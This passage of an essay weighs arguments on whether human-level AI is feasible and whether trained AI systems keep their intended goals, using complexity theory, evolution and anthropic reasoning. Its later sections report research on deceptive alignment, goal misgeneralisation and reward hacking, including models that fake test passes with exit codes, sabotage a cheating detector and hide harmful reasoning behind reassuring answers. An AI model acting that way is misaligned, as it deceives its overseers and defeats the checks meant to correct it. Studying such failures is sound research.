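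*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original proof, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. He doesn't claim to have shown that human-level AI is feasible, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. To repair the proof, someone would need a precise definition of human-like behaviour and an argument that its regularities don't make it learnable. On the evidence so far, the theorem is true of learning in general but hasn't been shown to apply to human minds.

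### Hard problems with easy cases

An intractability result is usually about the worst case. It means that no efficient method solves every example of a problem, although most of the examples people encounter may be easy. Sudoku is NP-hard when the grid can be any size, but a phone can solve a newspaper's puzzle instantly. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is also NP-hard, but in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points from a chip design and proved that no shorter one exists.

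Complexity theory has practical implications for the limits of AI and of people. Modern encryption relies on problems deliberately chosen to be hard in nearly every case, and no one has yet found an easy way to break the good codes. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* therefore goes too far when it concludes that the theory has no such implications because its results mainly concern fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) says that AI and other advances have brought "most of the good implications of P=NP" while codes remain unbreakable. That is roughly what one would expect if problems in nature and daily life have useful structure and the problems in cryptography were chosen to have none.

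Producing a mind may be tractable, like solving a newspaper sudoku, or intractable, like breaking a code. This is an empirical question, and evolution provides some evidence. Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that anyone who thinks physical processes produced human language, and that producing it is intractable unless P = NP, must accept either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P and NP differ than to accept such an unlikely event.

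A less drastic option is to give up the claim that this particular case was intractable. If the path to human intelligence had enough structure for selection to follow, P and NP can differ without evolution having needed extraordinary luck. This is close to the "friendly" world that Rich and colleagues suggest. The path may still be hard for gradient descent on text, which may need structure of a different kind. It is also hard to judge how much luck evolution had, because we could only observe a history in which it succeeded.

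### The prediction and the results of 2026

Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that AI systems would make large errors that no further progress could remove, and that rigorous tests would expose them. One version of this prediction, that AI will remain wrong "in exponentially many situations", is almost impossible to test. There are 2ⁿ situations that take n bits to describe, so if n is 1,000, a system that errs in only one in a billion situations still errs in about 10²⁹² of them. It is more useful to ask what share of situations a system gets wrong, and whether that share grows as situations become more complex.

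On some demanding tests, that share has fallen very quickly. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two problem sets differ slightly, but that can't account for much of the improvement.

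ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what van Rooij and colleagues mean by general ability. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) gives the best AI score at release as 0.50%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports two scores for Astra from the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the games, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

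The lower score, 62.7%, is fairer for comparing models, and it still leaves Astra well behind people. The 37-point gap shows how much can depend on engineering around the model, and a critic could say that OpenAI's engineers supplied part of the ability. But even the lower score is a huge improvement in six months, and the theorem gave no reason to expect it.

Open-ended work has gone less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research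 agents completed successfully. These failures are consistent with the prediction of lasting errors, but we would also expect them from systems that are still improving.

Van Rooij and colleagues can still call such systems decoys without contradiction. A benchmark covers a limited range of problems, while their claim is about the unlimited range of situations people can handle. If a system seems very human-like, they say, "you are not testing it critically enough". High scores in mathematics may even make a system less human-like, since hardly any person could match them. Their second reason is that good performance doesn't reveal how a system works. Two computers can sort the same list by different methods, so a machine that behaved exactly like a person might still be a poor explanation of human thought.

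But if every success is taken to show only that the test was too easy, no result could count against the claim. A fair test would fix its standard in advance. Independent examiners could sample situations from many parts of human life, make them steadily longer and more complicated, and ask judges to tell the system's responses from people's. If the judges kept failing and the error rate stayed about the same as complexity grew, that would be strong evidence that human behaviour is not one of the intractable cases. If performance instead fell towards chance, and more data and better methods didn't help, van Rooij and colleagues would have the evidence that their proof doesn't provide.

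## What one success on Earth can show

Evolution on Earth produced both human intelligence and the sonar of bats and dolphins. In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman explains why these two successes are not equally informative. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on our planet, so its presence is evidence that it is not that hard. But anyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve must belong to a species in which it did evolve. They will find a success in their own past even if intelligence failed to evolve on almost every other planet. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

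### The premise about luck

Shulman and Bostrom break Chalmers's argument into smaller steps, which makes it easier to see where the selection effect matters:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, engineers should not find it extremely difficult to build a machine with human-level intelligence.
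4. In that case, they will probably build one fairly soon.
5. So a machine of this kind is probably not far off.

They accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth. The third depends on how good engineers are at solving problems, and the evidence for that has to come from outside evolution. Someone confident enough in engineers wouldn't need the argument, since engineers that good might solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution.

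The selection effect casts doubt on the second premise, the step from "evolution did it here" to "evolution can do it fairly reliably". A plan to rerun evolution on computers also depends on this premise. If Earth was one lucky planet among a vast number, engineers who copied evolution's method would have to simulate the failed planets too, and the estimates of the computation evolution required would be far too low.

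Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, and a smooth series of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In either scenario, every evolved civilisation would find that evolution had produced its ancestors.

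This reasoning requires a universe large enough for intelligence to evolve somewhere even if it is hard. The observable universe has roughly 10²⁴ stars, so at odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ it would almost certainly contain no intelligent life. If nothing existed beyond it, our existence would be strong evidence against Hard Intelligence. But space may extend far beyond what we can see, perhaps infinitely, and in an infinite universe intelligence would evolve somewhere even at those odds.

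### The coin toss

People disagree about what you should infer from the fact that you exist. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two leading answers with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows these rules, but nobody can see or talk to anyone else. You then see that the number on your door is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

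The Self-Sampling Assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, which is the group you count yourself among. Suppose that group is everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 10 people in 1,000 are. Your room number is therefore 100 times as likely given heads, and the probability of heads is

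1 / (1 + 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99%.

The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so before you see your room number you should think tails 100 times as likely. Finding that you are in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by a factor of 100. The two factors cancel, so the probability of heads is 50%. This makes some sense, because ten people would be in your situation whichever way the coin landed.

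With the first assumption alone, the answer depends on the choice of reference class, and there is no agreed rule for choosing one. If the class included only people who already know that they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads would stay at 50%. Adding the second assumption removes this dependence, which counts in favour of that assumption.

The two assumptions give very different results for evolution. If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, then in both scenarios all of them come from a planet where evolution succeeded, so on the Self-Sampling Assumption our own success doesn't favour either scenario. By contrast, someone who initially thought it equally likely that sonar exists on 1% or 100% of planets like ours should, after finding it here, consider the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

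On the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence favours Non-hard Intelligence over Hard Intelligence by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because the Non-hard scenario contains so many more observers like us. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a factor of a trillion trillion, Non-hard Intelligence would still be favoured by a factor of 10⁹⁷⁶. Shulman and Bostrom say that a believer in the assumption should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

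Strictly, the assumption counts only observers whose evidence matches ours. We live on a planet where intelligence took 4.5 billion years to appear, and we see no sign of aliens. If intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere, fewer civilisations would have this evidence. The assumption therefore seems to favour a middle level of difficulty, at which intelligence evolves slowly but fairly reliably.

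A drawback of this reasoning is that it gives near-certainty about biology from almost no biological evidence. It also produces certainty in other fields, since anyone who reasons this way and gives even a tiny probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that they exist. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) mentions a theory that every planet has an unimaginable number of copies "on other planes". Someone who reasons this way would find that theory hard to refute.

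The Self-Sampling Assumption has strange consequences too. The best known is the Doomsday Argument, that humanity will probably end fairly soon, given our place in the order of everyone who will ever be born. One of the main reasons people defend the Self-Indication Assumption is that it blocks this argument.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Someone who doesn't accept the Self-Indication Assumption needs evidence that the selection effect doesn't bias. Our existence guarantees that everything necessary for human intelligence evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of it evolved a second time in animals that are not our ancestors. Convergent evolution, in which lineages independently develop the same ability, is therefore evidence about how hard that ability is to evolve.

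The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, and earthworms also descend from it. Yet octopuses use tools, remember, and communicate by changing their appearance. For their body size, they have more nervous tissue than fish or reptiles.

Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and deceive other birds to protect their food stores. Elephants, which split from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

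Research published in *Science* in 2025 strengthens the case from birds. Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues compared the developing brains of chickens, geckos and mice. Birds and mammals have similar circuits for processing sight and sound, but the neurons in those circuits form in different parts of the embryo's brain, at different times and with different genes active, so the circuits probably evolved separately. Another team, led by Henrik Kaessmann, found that many inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other neurons, are similar in birds and mammals. The circuits in both groups therefore probably include some components inherited from a common ancestor.

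Shulman and Bostrom argue that such cases should lower our overall probability that intelligence is hard to evolve. That probability is the sum of the probabilities of each way it could be hard. One way is that getting from a worm's nervous system to an animal that learns, remembers and uses tools took extraordinary luck. Evolution did this several times, which makes that possibility much less likely.

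But similar behaviour could come from different mechanisms, and some of them might not work on a larger scale. A chess program beats any person at chess, but nobody could turn it into a general thinker by making small changes. If a crow's brain has the same limit, we can learn little from it about the path to human intelligence.

The lineages may also have shared the same luck. They all evolved under the same laws of physics, on the same planet, and inherited neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once. Eyes show how a shared inheritance can help without being obvious. They evolved in many lineages and differ greatly in structure, but they all use opsins, proteins that the common ancestor already had. The wormlike ancestor may similarly have had some obscure feature that later made large brains possible. Shared luck may even have come after the lineages split. If the extinction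 of the dinosaurs opened the way for both clever birds and clever mammals, then crows and elephants depended on the same accident that we did.

Finally, no other species has reached human-level intelligence, so convergent evolution can't rule out a hard step between crows and people. But the absence of a second such species is only weak evidence for such a step. The first species to get there may prevent others from doing so, as people have by causing mass extinctions and taking over the role of dominant tool-user. Most civilisations would then have no equally intelligent species on their own planet, even if the last step were easy.

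### Carter's hard steps

The timing of evolution may also be evidence about how much luck was involved. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make complex life impossible in roughly another billion years, so people appeared about four-fifths of the way through the time available. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (2022) calls this coincidence puzzling because different processes determine how fast life evolves and how long a star lasts.

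In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter proposed an explanation for why we appeared as late as we did. If intelligence usually took far less time to evolve than a star like the Sun allows, we should have appeared early. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the usual time matched the star's lifetime. The remaining possibility is that intelligence usually takes far longer than the time available. It would then evolve on very few planets, and on those it must evolve before time runs out. Carter concluded that intelligent life is rare.

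In one model, evolution has to pass through several hard steps in order, each of which would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. Shulman and Bostrom explain it with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and we hear about it only if they succeed. In the successful attempts, even a lock that would normally take a million years takes an average of only 0.2 or 0.3 hours.

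The reason is that the million-year lock has practically the same tiny chance of opening in every minute. If it does open within the hour, any minute is about as likely as any other. The same is true of a lock that normally takes a thousand years. Several hard steps that all succeed are therefore like points placed at random along the available time and then put in order. If there are *n* steps and a planet is habitable for a time *T*, the average time of the *m*th step is

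*mT* / (*n* + 1)

and the average time left after the last step is *T*/(*n* + 1). These averages don't depend on how hard the steps were.

With four hard steps, the last one comes on average at 4/5 of the available time, which is about when people appeared. In the model, the chance of finishing at least that early is 0.8 raised to the power of the number of steps. That is 21% for seven steps, but only about two in ten billion for a hundred. So the human brain probably didn't need hundreds of hard steps to evolve.

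In *[LINK] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a forum discussion of Shulman and Bostrom's paper, one reply explains why this helps the argument from evolution. Engineers are more likely to succeed if they have to reproduce a few hard innovations rather than hundreds. Few of those innovations are likely to be recent. If there were seven hard steps and the last was human intelligence, the chance that any of the other six fell within the six million years since our line split from that of chimpanzees would be about 0.8%.

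But one hard step is enough to make intelligence extremely rare. The timing limits how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was, so it can't rule out a single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. It also can't reveal some dead ends. Suppose nervous systems evolve easily, but most early designs could never evolve into a human brain, and the first design to appear prevents the others from evolving. Most planets would then never produce human-like intelligence, and the timing on those that did would show no sign of this.

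Another commenter objected that the model leaves out mass extinctions, which can undo a step. Shulman and Bostrom reply that this matters less than it seems, because a longer history has more disasters but also more time for hard steps to happen.

### Whether any of the steps were hard

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a calculation. They considered up to four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sex and human intelligence. For the expected time of each, they started with a prior, a probability distribution that doesn't use the fossil record, and gave equal weight to every order of magnitude from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁰ billion years. They then updated the prior on when the transitions happened and corrected for the selection effect.

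With all four transitions included, the prior gives an 18% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of completing them in time. The update lowers this to 0.03%. It also raises the probability that the chance is below one in 10²⁴ from 29% to 89%. A chance that low would probably mean we are alone in the observable universe.

These results are much less secure than they look, because the fossil record can rule out only very fast steps. It fits a step that normally takes a trillion years about as well as one that takes a billion times longer, so the weight given to extremely slow steps depends on the prior's upper limit. In a model with three transitions, the probability that success had a better than 1% chance rises from 0.2% to 50% when that limit is lowered from 10¹⁰ billion years to about 16 billion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a low limit unrealistic,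 but they admit that any limit will be controversial. They also say that the Self-Indication Assumption would undermine their conclusion.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) question whether there were any hard steps. People usually propose a transition as a hard step because it seems to have happened only once. But other lineages may have made the same transition and died out without a trace. For instance, biologists long thought chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight, had originated only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found an amoeba whose ancestors had independently acquired similar structures about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them.

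The first success can also prevent a second. Early life eventually added oxygen to the atmosphere, which destroyed the conditions under which life had started. Mills and colleagues suggest that something similar may have happened with human intelligence, since our ancestors may have driven Neanderthals and other relatives to extinction.

Mills and colleagues explain our late arrival by the slow change of the planet. People need at least 53% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably had that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of Earth's history. If we start counting from then, people appeared some 400 million years into a period of perhaps 1.4 billion, which isn't late. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model, not a disproof of it.

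The Earth scientist Andrew Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends a revised version of the model that includes such delays. It took hundreds of millions of years for photosynthesis to fill the air with oxygen, and the next hard step could not happen until the planet was ready. If these waiting periods add up to *D*, the average time of the last step becomes

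(*nT* + *D*) / (*n* + 1)

With *T* at 5.7 billion years and *D* at 1.5 billion, the best fit falls from four hard steps to between two and three. Andrew Watson's candidates for the hard steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and people. He includes people because he sees no basic reason a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years.

Astronomers may be able to test these views by studying the air of distant planets. If oxygen-rich atmospheres made by living things are common, photosynthesis was not a hard step, but we would still learn little about how hard it is for brains to evolve. Signs of technology on many planets would be much more informative, because our own existence does not guarantee that civilisations exist elsewhere.

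### What is left of the argument

One example is enough to show that a mindless process can produce a mind, so the claim would hold even if the chance of it happening on Earth had been one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

The forecast that engineers will soon succeed is more vulnerable to the possibility that evolution was lucky, but how much depends on which step needed the luck. If intelligent life is rare because complex cells almost never evolve, the forecast is hardly affected, since engineers already have computers and don't need to evolve cells. Luck in the design of the first nervous systems or in the last step to human brains would weaken the forecast more.

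Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone gives Non-hard Intelligence a probability of 50% and divides the rest equally among four places where evolution might have needed extraordinary luck: before nervous systems, in the design of the first ones, between those and crow-like brains, and between crow-like and human brains. The last three could also be obstacles for engineers, so the probability of a relevant obstacle starts at 37.5%. If convergent evolution rules out the third place, this falls to about 29%, which still leaves substantial doubt. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, this doubt would almost disappear, so the strength of the forecast depends partly on an unsettled philosophical question.

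Results from AI research don't have this problem. People would exist whether or not gradient descent on present computers could produce a system that proves theorems or writes software, so we could easily have observed it fail. Its success is therefore informative, as the evolution of sonar is. The steep rise in AI test scores during 2026 is evidence that engineers can reach at least those abilities, and we can use it without choosing between the two assumptions.

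The success of language models is weaker evidence that evolution's path was easy, because they learn from human writing. If evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from crow-like brains to human ones, that writing already contains much of what the luck produced, so engineers who train models on it don't need the same luck.

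## The goals that selection leaves behind

Evolution's success on Earth is also the main evidence for a prediction about what trained machines will want. Selection shaped people for reproduction, yet many of them use contraception, so machines may also end up pursuing something other than what their developers trained them for. This is the most disputed form of the resemblance claim. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose fourth chapter has the title "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, it is their primary argument that nobody can give an AI the right goals by gradient descent. In premises, it goes roughly like this:

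1. Natural selection favoured traits only because they helped genes to spread.
2. It produced people who want other things, such as sex, tasty food and status, and who pursue them even when technology has cut their link to reproduction.
3. Training favours behaviour that scores well, and it doesn't fix the goals behind that behaviour either.
4. So a capable trained system will probably want something other than what its developers trained it for, and the difference will show when it has new options.

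The account of people comes from evolutionary psychology, where Tooby and his colleague Leda Cosmides wrote that organisms are better thought of as executing adaptations than as maximising fitness. Yudkowsky developed the idea in a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them ate better and left more children. Their descendants have the same taste buds but can eat ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors ate. Someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. A taste bud is a sensor connected to circuitry that makes a person want more of similar food. The history of reproduction explains why the sensor exists but isn't stored in it, just as a screwdriver doesn't contain its designer's intentions.

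Evolution could have made people want to spread their genes and relied on their intelligence to work out how. It didn't, though that might seem simpler. Part of Yudkowsky's explanation in *Thou Art Godshatter* is that people have understood natural selection for less than two centuries. Our ancestors had no concept of fitness, so selection could not give them a desire for it.

### Learned optimisation

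Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019) applied this reasoning to machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A person planning a meal is an optimiser by this definition, but a bottle cap isn't, even though people optimised it to hold water in.

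Scott Alexander gives a biological example in *Willpower, Human and Machine*. Evolution first gave organisms fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light. Later it gave animals drives, such as hunger, and they had to work out how to satisfy them. When Alexander opened his fridge and ate a slice of Swiss cheese, his hunger was inherited, but he had worked out for himself how to satisfy it.

Training might produce an optimiser for a similar reason, because a network can't store a separate response to every situation and a general search method takes up less room. The network would then have its own objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the mesa-objective, while the training process has the base objective. The same actions may serve both objectives throughout training but not afterwards. In the worst case, which they call deceptive alignment, the system understands that it is in training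 and behaves well so that training won't change its objective.

Two goals that earn the same rewards in training can lead to different behaviour afterwards. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so getting the coin and going right earned exactly the same rewards. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles as skilfully as before. The agents may not have used any internal search, so the problem doesn't depend on their being optimisers in Hubinger's sense.

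### Whether reproduction was the target

The writer Kaj Sotala disputes that evolution optimised people for fitness. He thinks that evolution optimises for traits, and that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait.

He illustrates this with a breeder who wants paler moths. The breeder has 100 moths, each with two copies of a gene that comes in a pale and a dark version. Of the 200 copies, 120 are pale and 80 are dark. The breeder prefers moths that look pale and lets 80 breed. If each of these passes on 100 copies, the next generation gets 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. A pale copy therefore has a fitness of 5,400/120 = 45, and a dark one 2,600/80 = 32.5. The breeder wanted pale moths, and fitness only measures how much the breeder favoured them.

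The arithmetic of selection would be the same if birds did the choosing, and their choices can change. When soot blackened English cities, dark moths became more common, and when the air got cleaner, the pale ones recovered. Sotala concludes that evolution selected people for a shifting collection of wants, such as sex, children and the safety of those children, and that people still have these wants. Developers can keep a training target constant, so the analogy suggests, if anything, that trained goals last.

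But both times the moths' colour changed, the colour that spread was the one that helped them survive and breed. A breeder who chooses a colour decides which moths will be fit, whereas in nature a colour spreads because it helps moths survive. Reproduction is therefore a reasonable name for what stayed constant. Self-play also has a shifting target, so this isn't unique to evolution.

Sotala is more persuasive about contraception. People limited the size of their families long before modern methods existed, often by infanticide. Anthropologists who studied the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, found that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom small children are a burden, also have fewer children than farmers, who can put theirs to work. A modern couple who stop at one child may be responding to their circumstances much as their ancestors did. Contraception can also increase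 fitness if spacing births lets more children survive.

Many people want children, but hardly anyone wants as many as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares have better evidence of this than contraception. They point out in *A lot of people want kids*, on the website for their book, that sperm banks have to pay their donors. If men wanted above all to spread their genes, they would pay the banks. People compete much harder for promotions and places at elite universities than to donate sperm. Most tyrants had the power to father thousands of children and didn't try. Birth rates have also fallen, from about five children per woman worldwide in the early 1960s to a little over two today.

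### Eight billion people

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* instead judges the outcome by population size. There are about eight billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so human intelligence was an enormous success by evolution's own measure. The essay also argues that if intelligent species commonly lost interest in reproducing, we would expect to find the remains of some that died out, such as ruined cities built by relatives of the elephant.

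The missing ruins are weak evidence, because few lineages may ever have been intelligent enough to leave any. Our own survival is subject to an observation selection effect, since we couldn't have observed a history in which we died out. The human population is better evidence, but it shows only what people's wants have led to so far, and reliable contraception has been common for just 60 years or so, or two to three generations.

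In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares argues that people don't want to spread their genes for its own sake. Most people would be horrified by an offer to kill them and use their atoms to build a machine that spreads their genes as efficiently as possible, though a being that cared only about its genes would welcome it. People love their children without caring much that those children contain DNA. If parents could move their children's minds into computers and give them better lives there, many might do so, even though their genes would disappear.

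Whether evolution succeeded therefore depends on what one wants to predict. The population figures are relevant to how a system behaves while its options resemble those it had during training. Soares and Yudkowsky worry about what the system would do with much greater power, and Soares's offer is relevant to that question.

### How directly training acts

Pope accepts that human values have little to do with fitness, but says we should expect this, because selection could change the brain only through genes, whereas gradient descent directly changes what a network has learned. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while selection makes one small adjustment per generation.

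This account easily explains why people want ice cream. Evolution produced circuitry that rewards people for eating sugar and fat, so when someone eats ice cream, the circuitry fires and the person learns to want more. It implies that developers should avoid rewarding bad behaviour, which can be hard but doesn't require a new kind of AI.

Pope also denies that our ancestors were "trained" in one environment and modern people "deployed" in another. Each person's brain starts learning afresh, so ancient and modern people are more like two training runs of the same program on different data. But millions of women who had grown up without the contraceptive pill were taking it within a few years of its approval in 1960. Pope would answer, correctly, that brains keep learning from rewards throughout life. A language model's weights, however, usually stay fixed in use, so it does face new conditions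 after its training has stopped.

Critics also point out that people acquired the concept of fitness after evolution had built their drives, whereas a language model learns about honesty and kindness from human text before developers start training it to be honest and kind. The later training can therefore strengthen something already in the model. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that knowing about a goal is different from having it, since biologists understand fitness and still use contraception. But developers can reward a model for acting on the concepts it has learned, while evolution had no chance to reward biologists for acting on the concept of fitness.

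The defenders mainly answer the point about direct training by saying that gradient descent changes weights directly, but the loss depends only on the outputs those weights produce. If two networks give the same answers to every training example, they have the same loss, even if one has the goal of helping people and the other of winning approval. Nobody designs the goal that leads to those answers. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the result as a "mostly-working answer" that a simple optimiser stumbled on by adjusting a hundred billion numbers. They expect even a system trained to be very good at prediction to have other goals, and *If Anyone Builds It* says it would probably have "all sorts of weird and alien pursuits".

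*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, makes a good case that machine learning leaves far less room for odd goals than evolution did. Evolution provided very little feedback, essentially a count of surviving genes, so many different sets of drives could have scored equally well. Developers can supply billions of examples of the exact output they want. Training also seems to favor simple solutions among those that fit the examples. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and found that it had learned a real method for doing such sums.

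However, dense feedback helps only to the extent that it is accurate. Suppose people rate 100,000 answers for honesty and are mistaken about 3% of them. "Tell the truth" and "say what the rater believes" earn the same reward on 97,000 answers, but only the second rule is rewarded on the other 3,000. More ratings of the same quality would favour the wrong rule even more clearly. Feedback on addition problems doesn't have this weakness, because a program can check the answers.

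### What one example is worth

Pope compares evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns who used landmines as hubcaps. Its cars sometimes exploded, but other companies can learn nothing from this, because they know the cause and don't use landmines. To repeat evolution's failure, he says, developers would have to build an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times as much optimisation as the outer process gets, and let it run unsupervised. He adds that nobody would do this even to make AI more capable, since it would waste almost all the computation.

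Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain more generally that Yudkowsky and Soares argue from parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard is too strict. We can explain most historical events in detail, and the details never match the next case exactly, so the same standard would rule out nearly every argument from precedent. This objection is fair in general, but Pope has named a specific cause and argued that it won't recur, so defenders of the analogy need to name a different cause that evolution and training share. The best candidate is that both shape a system according to its results, regardless of the motives that produced them.

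*The Standard Analogy* mentions two cases with that same cause. Breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop and got aggressive birds that made their neighbours lay less. Experimenters selected insects for smaller groups and got insects that ate larvae, when they might have expected insects that had fewer young. In both cases the animals met the criterion in a way nobody wanted. The optimist in the dialogue accepts these examples, but breeders have also produced loyal dogs, so the optimist concludes only that people who select for something have to think hard about what else would satisfy the test.

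### Models that learned to cheat

Experiments on language models provide more direct evidence than hens do. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), mostly at the AI company Anthropic and including Hubinger, who worked on the 2019 paper, describe one such experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. One trick is to end the program early with the exit code that normally signals success, so the test software records a pass. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks where such tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

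At about the same point in training, the model's behaviour got worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks, in ways that nobody had trained into it. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked simple questions, such as what its goals were, in about half of its responses it reasoned privately about harmful aims and then gave a reassuring answer.

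The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, using prompts that looked like chat conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in chats but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. More varied safety training helped, and so did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Told this, it still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

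These percentages don't measure how often normal training goes wrong, because the researchers supplied the tricks and picked vulnerable tasks. But the mechanism seems general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The trained model then gave misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions about 20% of the time, saying for example that AIs should enslave people. The original model never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples had the same code but the user asked for it to be insecure for a computer security class.

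The evolutionary analogy fits parts of these results. The model that behaved well in chats and badly as an agent most closely matches the contraception argument, because training had produced good behaviour only in the conditions it covered. The cheating is a different kind of failure, because the model did exactly what the reward favoured, whereas people who use contraception depart from what selection favoured. The reward was a poor measure of what the developers wanted.

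The analogy did not predict these results in any detail. It implies only that trained systems will end up with unintended goals, which almost any bad outcome would confirm. Nothing in the history of human evolution suggests that learning to cheat on programming tests would lead a model to sabotage research, or that giving it permission to cheat would largely prevent this. A better explanation is that the model had learned about people from a great deal of human writing, and training it to do what it took to be wrong made it act more like a bad person in general. If so, the goals came from that writing, and they are less alien than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Before publishing, Betley's team asked researchers to rate how surprising they found each item on a list of possible findings, which included the real ones. The researchers rated the real ones very surprising, even though many of them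 had presumably heard the argument about contraception.

### How far good behaviour carries over

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. In later discussion Sotala accepted a weaker form of the argument, that behaviour produced for one purpose won't necessarily serve that purpose in new conditions. He rejects the stronger form, that a trained system will by default turn out almost unrecognisably different from what its developers wanted. The contraception example supports the weaker form. To support the stronger form, its defenders have to say how far a system's goals will be from the intended ones and how much the difference matters.

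The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* thinks training might have to get 100 bits of an AI's goals right for the future to go well. A random guess would succeed about once in 10³⁰ tries, and making a model behave more like a human might supply only a few of those bits. The optimist suspects that far more goals would lead to a good future, so an approximate version of human values might be good enough. Human evolution can't settle the disagreement, because nobody knows what share of possible drives would have passed selection, or how many of those drives people would now call good.

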